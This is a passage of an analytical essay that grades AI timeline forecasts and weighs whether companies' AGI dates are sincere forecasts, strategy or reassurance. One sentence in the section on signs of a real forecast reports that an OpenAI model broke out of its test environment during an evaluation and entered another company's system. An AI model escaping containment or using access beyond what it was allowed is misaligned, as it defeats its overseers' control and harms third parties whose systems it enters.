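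But some forecasters did well over part of the same period. The 421 people who filled in AI Digest's survey around the start of 2025 expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of that year, and Epoch AI reports that the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for simple computer-use tasks (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and hacking tasks (62% forecast, 82% actual). Their forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. They expected 88%, and the best score was 81%, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo. AI companies also earned about twice as much revenue as they expected. Many of these people took short timelines seriously, which may have made them more willing than most to expect fast progress in AI.

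Todd and most other forecasters were also right to expect no large effects on economic growth or employment by now. An analysis published by the foundation Open Philanthropy looked at an earlier Metaculus forecasting tournament with cash prizes. It found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

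### The 2016 and 2022 surveys

AI Impacts' surveys of researchers have a longer record. In 2016 the group asked 352 researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay or beating the best players at the video game Angry Birds. Alexander graded their answers about seven years later in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Among the milestones that had been reached or whose predicted date had passed, the researchers' predictions were too early six times and too late six times. Only one result, Angry Birds, fell outside their 90% confidence range. They correctly predicted 2023 for the history essay.

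The 2022 survey used the same questions, but its forecasts were far less accurate. Nine of the milestones had happened by the time Alexander graded them, all earlier than the median prediction, and eight fell outside the 90% range. Some had already happened when the researchers answered. An AI had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the 2022 median for winning that tournament was 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

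Alexander suspects that the researchers were giving a number of years that sounded right rather than predicting a date. Someone with no worked-out view may answer "six years" for a problem that seems hard but not hopeless, and would say the same in 2016 or 2022. Predicted dates would move six years later between the surveys if everyone did this, and wouldn't move at all if everyone had a fixed date in mind. The median shift was three years. If he is right, the 2016 group was partly lucky, because a typical answer of a few years happened to match AI's actual progress.

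Their more distant dates have since proved wrong too. The median forecast for when AI would prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey, but AI was doing this by 2026. When Alexander graded the 2016 survey, the 2066 date was still more than forty years away, so he couldn't count it as a miss. Checking a set of forecasts early tests only the near dates, and a date for superintelligence is usually one of the distant ones.

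Researchers were also poor at judging which tasks AI would master first. The correlation between the order they expected and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. They expected AI to master Angry Birds first, but it still hadn't beaten the best players when Alexander wrote. This is a reason to be wary of any forecast that assumes one supposedly hard task will hold everything else back.

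### How AI 2027 has done so far

The month-by-month story in *AI 2027* gave its authors many numbers to check. Lifland and Kokotajlo express the results as a pace multiplier, where 1 means that reality is keeping up with the story and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. In simple terms,

pace = months the story took to reach a level ÷ months reality took to reach it.

For example, in the story, a leading AI company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so on this measure progress was roughly a third as fast as predicted.

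As of February 2026, overall AI progress was about 65% as fast as AI 2027 had predicted. The scenario starts in April 2025 and reaches full automation of coding 21 months later. At 65% of that pace, full automation would take 32 months and arrive in December 2027, and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo put both dates later still, in mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

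The 65% depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, so they averaged within categories first to stop it from dominating. They report that treating all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Their choice was sensible, since they care more about what AI can do than about how many chips it uses, but at 84%, full automation of coding would arrive in May 2027 instead of December.

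The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. For time horizons, the result depends on which forecast is checked. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the group's published curve, which contained an error.

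By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70–90%, depending on which measures the forecasters included and how they averaged them. Some of the rise came from new data, but the forecasters had also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, where the pace had been very slow. This grade and the earlier one therefore don't cover the same predictions. In November, Lifland and colleagues reported that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the story. If reality took 19 months to get where the story got in 24, its pace on that measure was about 126%. In August, the same kind of measure had been one of the furthest behind. The jump probably reflects how little anyone knew about the quantity as well as how fast it was changing, particularly since the new value rests on METR's guess about how much of Anthropic's acceleration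 is due to AI.

The non-numerical predictions have a mixed record. Kokotajlo and colleagues correctly expected personal-assistant agents to be unreliable and little used in 2025 while coding agents took off. They imagined one American company leading by three to nine months, but the actual lead was two months at most. They also imagined China merging its AI projects in mid-2026 and prioritizing more computing power, which doesn't seem to have happened. Their least accurate numerical prediction was how much the public would care about AI.

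In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* found that nearly everything the scenario predicted for August had happened by the end of September, and concluded that reality was only about a month behind. One reader replied that the scenario had been running for just four months by August, so a month's delay meant progress was 20–25% slower than predicted. Both figures describe the same result, but the percentage makes it clearer that the delay will grow if progress continues at that pace.

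### Company claims that have come due

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions about AI and had settled five of them by September 2026. Heads of AI companies made three of those five, and the site marks all three as missed. Todd's much kinder verdict on company leaders is consistent with this. If something promised for June arrives in September, the forecast is a miss when scored by its deadline but fairly good when scored by the length of the delay.

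In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of all code within three to six months and all of it within a year, according to Fore (2025) in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*. Read as a claim about all the world's code by September 2025, the 90% forecast failed. AI Forecast Ledger lists it as failed, and Palazzolo and Drew agree in *Why Anthropic’s Coding Prediction Hasn’t Panned Out*. A more charitable reading limits the claim to Anthropic's own code. That is easier to satisfy because the company's staff use AI so heavily, but it isn't what the press reported, and outsiders would have to trust Anthropic's count. The result could also depend on whether the 90% refers to lines of code or to programming work, since a programmer who lets AI write nine lines in ten may still spend most of the day deciding what the program should do and checking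 that it does it.

In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". He hedged with "guess" and "probably", but if he meant better than every person at every kind of thinking, the forecast was plainly wrong at the end of 2025. On a looser reading, AI would only have to beat everyone in one important field. Mathematics was a strong candidate, but Google DeepMind's best result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was five problems out of six. Some of the teenagers who compete also achieve gold-medal scores like this one, so the result doesn't support Musk's claim.

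On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) regards this as Musk's old prediction with the date pushed back two years. The new claim is somewhat narrower, because it excludes physical work, but otherwise the criticism is fair. Marcus offered to bet Musk a million dollars on each prediction and got no reply. But critics' records need checking too, since Marcus was wrong about Schmidt's forecast for mathematics.

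Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Companies did begin paying for agents that did useful work. By September, Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. The prediction can be called correct if being used at work counts as joining the workforce. AI Forecast Ledger marks it as missed, which makes sense if agents had to do a job as an employee would. Replacing staff with agents was still proving difficult in 2026. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links to a report on Meta's abandoned plan to reorganise around AI, which included cutting some teams by 60%. It also links to a Stanford study that found entry-level employment down 19% in fields affected by AI, but that doesn't show that agents took the jobs, or that they did so in 2025.

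OpenAI has the best result of the four, with its goal of an AI research intern by September 2026. Altman called the date "plausible" when he announced the goal in October 2025, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). OpenAI met the goal on time if the system only has to do a few days' research work sometimes, with a person guiding it. If an intern has to be dependable, it's doubtful that OpenAI met the goal, because unaided agents failed more than half of tasks lasting two to four hours in the company's own figures that November. The first reading is reasonable, since human interns need supervision too, but OpenAI assessed its own result.

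This success isn't among the 11 predictions on AI Forecast Ledger. The site says it logs the "loudest" predictions, and people tend to be loud about bold claims, which are more likely to fail. A list of the companies' more routine product targets would probably make them look more reliable. Three misses out of three is also a tiny sample. Leaders whose claims came true half the time would still miss all three one time in eight.

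Whether a forecast is judged correct can also depend on which test the scorer chooses. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth is a good test of Hinton's career advice, but not of his prediction about how well machines would read scans, because hospitals could hire more radiologists even if the machines were better at it.

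### From benchmarks to superintelligence

A forecaster can predict benchmark scores well and still be far off about what AI can do at work. Naam estimates that in September 2026 the best model's 80% time horizon on METR-style tasks was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes that OpenAI measured on its own research work. In a separate comparison, the horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario were 111 times OpenAI's figure. The 26.7 hours is only an estimate, but even a ratio of ten would matter to anyone predicting when AI could replace a research team.

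Todd's rule for company leaders has a similar problem with longer promises. Something a leader expects in two years will take two to six years if delays grow with the length of the promise, but only two to three if leaders are up to a year late regardless of length. Eighteen months of evidence isn't enough to tell which is right. If delays do grow, even Musk's April 2024 claim could come true as late as April 2029 and still fit the rule.

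Superintelligence may also depend on a feedback loop in automated research that had hardly begun during the period Todd scored. Forecasters who correctly extended the trend in FrontierMath scores have shown that they can judge how fast AI improves while people run the research, but that skill may not carry over once AI runs it. The superforecasters who predicted too little progress for 2026 could still be right to expect AGI in the 2040s if the loop soon fades.

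The next important forecast to check is Anthropic's. In March 2025, the company said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic's descriptions don't fully specify what would count, so Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* infers a more exact test. The AI would have to do all or nearly all AI research by itself, at least as fast as people could. It would also have to be able to take over nearly all the scientific research that staff could do remotely at most companies. A model that wrote all of Anthropic's code but needed people to choose its experiments would fail this test, even if Anthropic described it as smarter than a Nobel laureate.

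## Reading a company's date as forecast, strategy or reassurance

Why a company gave a date is a separate question from whether the date is accurate. Anthropic's date of late 2026 or early 2027 could be wrong even if everyone at the company believed it, or right even if the company published it only to influence policy. Readers usually need some view of the company's reasons long before they can find out whether the date was right.

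A company's date works as a *forecast* if it depends on what the company's leaders believe, so that they would have given a later date if they had expected AI later. It works as *strategy* if the company chose it for what it would get people to do, such as invest, take a job, pass a law or agree to a limit. It works as *reassurance* if the company chose it to persuade regulators or the public that there is still time. Outsiders can't see motives, but they can look for signs of each:

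| What to check | Forecast | Strategy | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Fixed in advance, and outsiders can test it | Loose enough to fit several outcomes | A danger threshold that the company measures itself |
| Audiences | Everyone hears the same date and the same caveats | People who decide on money or laws hear the most useful date | The public hears more confidence than the company has in private |
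| New evidence | The date moves in either direction, with a reason | The date stays wherever it is useful | "Not yet" lasts until an outsider looks |
| Conduct | The company would lose money if it were wrong | Little that the company does depends on the date | Preparations inside run ahead of the public statement |

A company's statement can be a forecast, a strategy and a reassurance at once. Suppose the head of an invented company, Halden, tells a newspaper that superintelligence is three years away and that Halden's current models are far below the level at which they would be dangerous. The date encourages investors to hurry, while the claim about current models tells regulators that they don't need to. The head of Halden may sincerely believe both claims. Showing that a date is useful to a company therefore doesn't show that the company made it up. The date could still be right, though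 readers might want to know how the company benefits from it.

### Raising money on a near date

Companies that build advanced AI need more money than almost any business has needed before. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must submit before selling shares to the American public, on 26 October. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has raised $141 billion and committed to about $800 billion of computing power. Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. An investor who thought recursive self-improvement was twenty years away would have little reason to buy the shares.

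A near date also helps a company hire. A researcher who expects the field's most important work to happen within three years will want to be at a leading company now, and will value its shares more highly.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) is the most developed academic version of this suspicion. Ordinary hype about a product rises and then collapses when the product disappoints. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some vague point in the future, so nobody can check the promise now and the excitement can last much longer. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI's vagueness sustains deep hype. A narrowly defined technology such as insulin either works or doesn't, and its promoters struggle to recover if it fails, whereas AGI has no agreed definition, use, date or value, so its promoters can change any of these after a disappointment.

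The money comes from venture capitalists, who back companies that have no profits yet, so what they pay depends on a story about the future. A grander story attracts more investors, and their money then makes the story look more credible. Belsunces Gonçalves also sees a political programme behind the story, in which technology leaders present themselves as the proper guardians of humanity's future and treat democratic regulation as outdated.

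This accurately describes how some company leaders talk. Altman's claims about the singularity and Brockman's "spiritual concept" of AGI are promises that no result could contradict. But the argument explains why people would keep believing in AGI if it were far off. It needs separate evidence that AGI is far off, because investment would also pour in and leaders would make sweeping statements if AGI were close.

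It also fits 2026 less well than it would have fitted 2023. Some of the promises now have dates only a year or two away, and a company trying to avoid being checked would probably choose later ones. Anthropic also no longer depends only on stories about the future. Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion and describes the company as profitable.

Williams is sceptical about speed and scale, but rejects the idea that people who expect superintelligence soon are charlatans like Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company Theranos had no working product. Williams wasn't replying to the deep hype paper, but the points apply to it. AI demonstrably works in many fields, and many people who expect superintelligence soon aren't employed by AI companies. Some of them also have better forecasting records than the doubters. In 2022 a group of superforecasters gave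 a 2.3% chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025.

Outsiders' views on timelines are only partly independent of the companies, since outsiders read company announcements and use company products. Still, people with nothing to sell have looked at the same trends and arrived at similar dates, which counts against the strongest form of the hype argument.

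### The AGI clause

For several years, a declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI would have had direct financial consequences. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had a licence to use its technology. Under the terms that OpenAI described in 2023, the licence covered only technology from before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. By declaring AGI, OpenAI could have cut its main partner off from its best models.

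This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, or at least to remind Microsoft that it could, and gave Microsoft a reason to want a demanding definition. In December 2024 *The Information* reported that the two companies had agreed to define AGI as a system capable of generating about $100 billion in profit. This definition has little to do with intelligence, because an extremely capable AI might fail to meet it if competition kept prices low, while a merely useful one might meet it if enough people paid for it.

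OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their agreement in October 2025. The new terms required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those made after AGI. OpenAI would still have stopped paying Microsoft a share of its revenue once the panel verified AGI. By September 2026, when Brockman said that AGI had arrived, a declaration no longer had any effect under the agreement.

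As a result, statements that OpenAI made about AGI at different times don't carry the same information. When Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, Microsoft's negotiators had good reason to read the post closely, so it could have been partly a bargaining move. Brockman's announcement can't have been one. But OpenAI would have needed strong evidence to make a formal declaration under the old contract, because a weak one would have started a serious legal dispute, whereas a company can use the term AGI at a product launch without such evidence.

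### Limits on capability as terms for rivals

In November 2026 OpenAI began asking other companies to agree on how capable AI should be allowed to become. Pachocki published an essay on the 22nd proposing a way to measure this, and eight days later Altman and Brockman argued for limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. The proposal gives no date, but it is evidence that OpenAI doesn't think superintelligence is decades away, since a company has little reason to negotiate limits on something that distant.

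Pachocki's measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word fragment after initial training and before any later training. Researchers usually quote its logarithm, called the loss, and a lower loss is better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when the company's models began to solve open mathematics problems. Using natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing between 2.7 equally likely fragments, and a loss of 0.76 to choosing between 2.1. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could monitor their models' behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone.

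Limits like these could serve a company's interests, depending on how they work. A fixed ceiling hurts the leader most, because rivals can catch up while it waits. A speed limit tends to preserve the existing lead. A ceiling on initial training alone least restricts the company that is best at the later stages, and OpenAI was early to rely on those. Each company would also measure loss on its own private code, and The Rupture Brief points out that neither OpenAI essay names an outside verifier.

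Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Kaplan noted that two companies' figures aren't comparable if each uses its own code. A limit on loss would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. All of that difference came from later training, so a limit on loss would have missed it.

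Kaplan also suggested placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's proposed principles for legislation include this idea, along with a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These terms suit Anthropic, which had already told investors that it would accept embedded evaluators but that most other measures would have to apply to the whole industry.

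Kaplan's objection and OpenAI's warning are both technically sound, whoever benefits from them. The companies' sacrifices are better evidence of their sincerity than their requests to others. A company gives up almost nothing by calling for a limit that starts only when every rival agrees. OpenAI gave up more by publishing years of private measurements, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. These actions make it more likely that OpenAI's leaders believe very powerful AI is close, though they are weaker evidence for any particular year.

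### A danger threshold "not yet" reached

To reassure people, a company will more often name a level of capability that would call for extra precautions, and report that its models are below it, than give a distant date, which is seldom done. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets such a threshold for automated AI research. As Cotra summarises it, a model crosses the threshold when two conditions hold. Overall progress must be, or be about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than extra computing power or other inputs.

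Anthropic said in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that it had not reached this point, though SiliconANGLE noted that the company was less confident of this than before. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It was withholding its most powerful model from release, but not slowing development in general.

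METR read both the public version of the report and a private one. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, its central estimate in the private version was just under 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

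The public sentence accurately gave Anthropic's best guess but omitted how close that guess was to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2, and a company's central estimate is 1.9, with uncertainty that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. The company can honestly report that the true value is probably below 2 while believing there is a 37% chance that it is above. A regulator who hears "not yet" is unlikely to realize that the chance could be more than one in three.

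In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both findings can be true because an early-warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger. People who could be harmed would still want to know as soon as it was crossed, and METR's review came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it assessed.

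Something similar had happened earlier in the year, when METR reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report and did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic updated the threshold between the February and August reports, so "not crossed" did not mean quite the same thing in both.

None of this shows that Anthropic set out to mislead anyone. It invited METR in, let it read the private version and left it free to reach its own conclusions, which a company trying to hide something would be unlikely to do. The wording may have come from people who had to answer yes or no and whose central estimate fell just on the "no" side. But it would have given readers the same false comfort whether or not anyone intended it, and without METR they would have had no way to know the comfort was false.

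### Incentives in both directions

It is tempting to correct for company bias by adding a few years to every date. That would make sense if companies only ever gained from sounding early, but the gains depend on the audience:

| Audience | What an early date can gain | What a late date can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Larger returns that arrive sooner | A company that looks normal, with no deadline to miss soon |
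| Governments | Support for export controls, power stations and data centres | Fewer rules, because strict ones seem premature |
| Job candidates | A reason to join now | Recruits who would refuse to work on something dangerous |
| Rivals | Pressure to agree on limits | Less reason to race |
| The public | Attention and customers | Less fear, and less support for a ban |

Both pressures can shape a single company document. In its S-1 filing, Anthropic listed for investors the risk that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Yet Mowshowitz finds that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger, because Anthropic wants to have a grand mission and also look like an ordinary business.

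Policy can show the same mixture. When Anthropic published a post in June about pausing development and recursive self-improvement, it said that "the window to investigate the questions together is here". But Fortune (2026) observed that the company's revised safety policy left it much less constrained than before. Kaplan had defended that revision by arguing that stopping alone while competitors continued wouldn't help anyone. His position is coherent, but it is also convenient, because it lets a company warn of the danger and keep working until everyone else agrees to stop.

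Knowing that a company has an incentive therefore doesn't tell a reader which way to adjust its date. The reader also has to ask who the company was addressing and what it wanted from them. The track record helps somewhat. Company leaders have recently been a little too optimistic, while most outsiders were far too cautious, so adding several years to every company date would have made those dates less accurate.

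### Signs of a real forecast

A date is more likely to be a forecast if it comes with a probability and a milestone that someone else could check. Hassabis's 50% chance by the end of the decade has a number and a deadline, though experts could disagree about whether a system had "all human cognitive abilities". Altman's "eve of the singularity" has neither. A probability is useful even though one event can't prove it wrong. If a leader gives 70% to ten claims and only three come true, outsiders have reason to trust that leader's next 70% less.

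Company leaders speak in public so often that it is easy to check whether they tell different audiences the same thing. Altman has been fairly consistent about limits. A week after OpenAI published its proposal, he defended it on a venture capital firm's podcast, whose listeners were unlikely to want a call for caps. According to Stanciuc, he told them he didn't have high confidence that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people.

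Anthropic is harder to judge. Kaplan wrote in December that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", five weeks after the company told investors that closing the loop was central to its business. The two statements are compatible if humans keep overseeing the loop, but an investor and a regulator could still form quite different ideas of how fast Anthropic intends to move.

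What a company does is usually better evidence than what it says, provided that its actions only make sense if the date is right. Spending often fails this test. Managers with no opinion about superintelligence might have signed Anthropic's $800 billion of commitments just by extrapolating their own sales. The commitments equal almost twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, but revenue grew 45% in that quarter. If it kept growing that fast every quarter, Anthropic would take in more than $800 billion over the next two years.

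Safety preparation can also be ambiguous evidence of when a company expects superintelligence. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI shouldn't train or deploy a model without a credible case that people can control and monitor it, and the company has paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards. Pausing loses time in a close race, so it is good evidence that OpenAI takes its models' abilities seriously. But one of its models had broken out of its test environment during an evaluation and got into another company's system. After an accident like that, a company might pause even if it thought superintelligence was thirty years off.

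Spending that pays off only if the date is right would be stronger evidence that a company believes its date. A company that expected AI to do all its research by 2028 might stop hiring junior researchers or refuse long office leases for research teams. It might also pay a lot for contract terms that matter only after AGI. Microsoft secured rights to post-AGI models in 2025, but as one part of a much larger deal, so outsiders can't tell what either side thought those rights were worth.

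Legally binding disclosures deserve more weight than interviews, since American investors can sue a company over an important false statement or omission in its registration documents. That gives weight to Anthropic's statement to investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. But a company is much more likely to be sued for omitting a real risk than for listing one that never happens, so lawyers include almost every risk. The statement is therefore good evidence that Anthropic thought the threshold might be close, but poor evidence that it thought crossing it was likely.

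The same sentence is a better example of revision. Anthropic went from "not yet" in August to "may imminently" by early November, as evidence of acceleration built up. People who are forecasting revise their statements this way. A date that is always two years away, whatever happens, probably doesn't depend on evidence.

### How far a statement should move a reader

A company's statement is weaker evidence of its beliefs if the company would probably have made it anyway. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company privately expects superintelligence within three years. The company then announces that superintelligence is coming soon. The reader thinks there was a 90% chance of this announcement if the company believed it and a 60% chance if it didn't, because the announcement helps with fundraising either way.

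Picture 100 companies in this position. Thirty believe that superintelligence is near, and 27 of them say so. Of the 70 that don't believe it, 42 say so too. That makes 69 announcements, of which 27 are sincere, or 39%. As a formula, with *B* for "the company believes it" and *S* for "the company says it",

P(*B* given *S*) = P(*B*) × P(*S* given *B*) ÷ [P(*B*) × P(*S* given *B*) + P(not *B*) × P(*S* given not *B*)].

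The announcement has raised the reader's estimate only from 30% to 39%. Now suppose that making it without believing it would hurt the company, perhaps because the company has to publish data that help its rivals, and that a company without the belief would make it with probability only 0.2. Then 14 of the 70 companies without the belief make the announcement. Of the 41 companies that now make it, 27 are sincere, so the reader's estimate should rise to 66%.

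When companies can easily make announcements they don't believe, silence can be more informative than an announcement. In the first case, only 3 of the 30 believers stay quiet, compared with 28 of the 70 unbelievers. A reader who hears nothing should lower their estimate that the company is a believer from 30% to about 10%, a bigger change than an announcement would have caused. If nearly every AI company is telling investors that superintelligence is close, one that conspicuously doesn't deserves closer attention.

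Repeating an announcement should add very little evidence. The easy-to-make announcement multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. Applying that factor to each of ten interviews would raise the reader's estimate from 30% to 96%, which is absurd, because a company that says "soon" once to please investors will say it ten times for the same reason.

The second probability is hard to choose. It should be around 0.6 or higher for interviews, keynote speeches and open letters, and lower for admissions that help competitors, delay a product or alarm customers. Reasonable people will choose different numbers, but writing them down at least shows where they disagree. Someone who thinks all company talk is hype has in effect set both probabilities to 0.9, so no announcement could change their mind.

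### From what a company believes to what is true

A reader who knew exactly what a company believed would still have to decide whether the company was right. Suppose that superintelligence arrives within three years in 40% of the cases where the company expects it to, and in 15% of the cases where it doesn't. Before the announcement, the reader's estimate of the chance that it arrives in that time is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 15%, or about 23%. The table shows the estimate after each kind of statement, and repeats the calculation for a company whose beliefs are a much better guide, with 60% and 10% in place of 40% and 15%.

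| | Before any statement | After a cheap statement | After a costly statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the company believes it | 30% | 39% | 66% |
| Chance of arrival, if its beliefs are a modest guide | 23% | 25% | 31% |
| Chance of arrival, if its beliefs are a good guide | 25% | 30% | 43% |

If the company's judgement is only a modest guide to when superintelligence will arrive, a statement it could easily make without believing it raises the chance of arrival by the stated date by about two percentage points. Complete certainty that the company was sincere would bring that chance to only 40%. Whether Altman or Amodei "really believes it" therefore matters less than the heated arguments about it suggest, and much less than how good the company's judgement is.

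The main reason to think a company's judgement might be good is that it has unpublished evidence. At Anthropic, this includes most of the evidence METR found most informative, which anyone estimating the company's progress from public data alone would miss.

Having the material doesn't settle how to read it, though, and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure. A company's sincere forecast can also be too early, because the people who join these companies tend to be optimistic about AI and then spend their days with colleagues who agree.

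The advantage also shrinks for dates further in the future. A company that has already trained its next model knows a lot about what it will release in six months, and outsiders should give its claims about that period considerable weight. But whether automated research will keep accelerating in 2029 depends on things no company has observed yet, such as how quickly new ideas run out when AI does all the work. The company's leaders have seen little evidence on that question that outsiders haven't, apart from the first few months of the trend.
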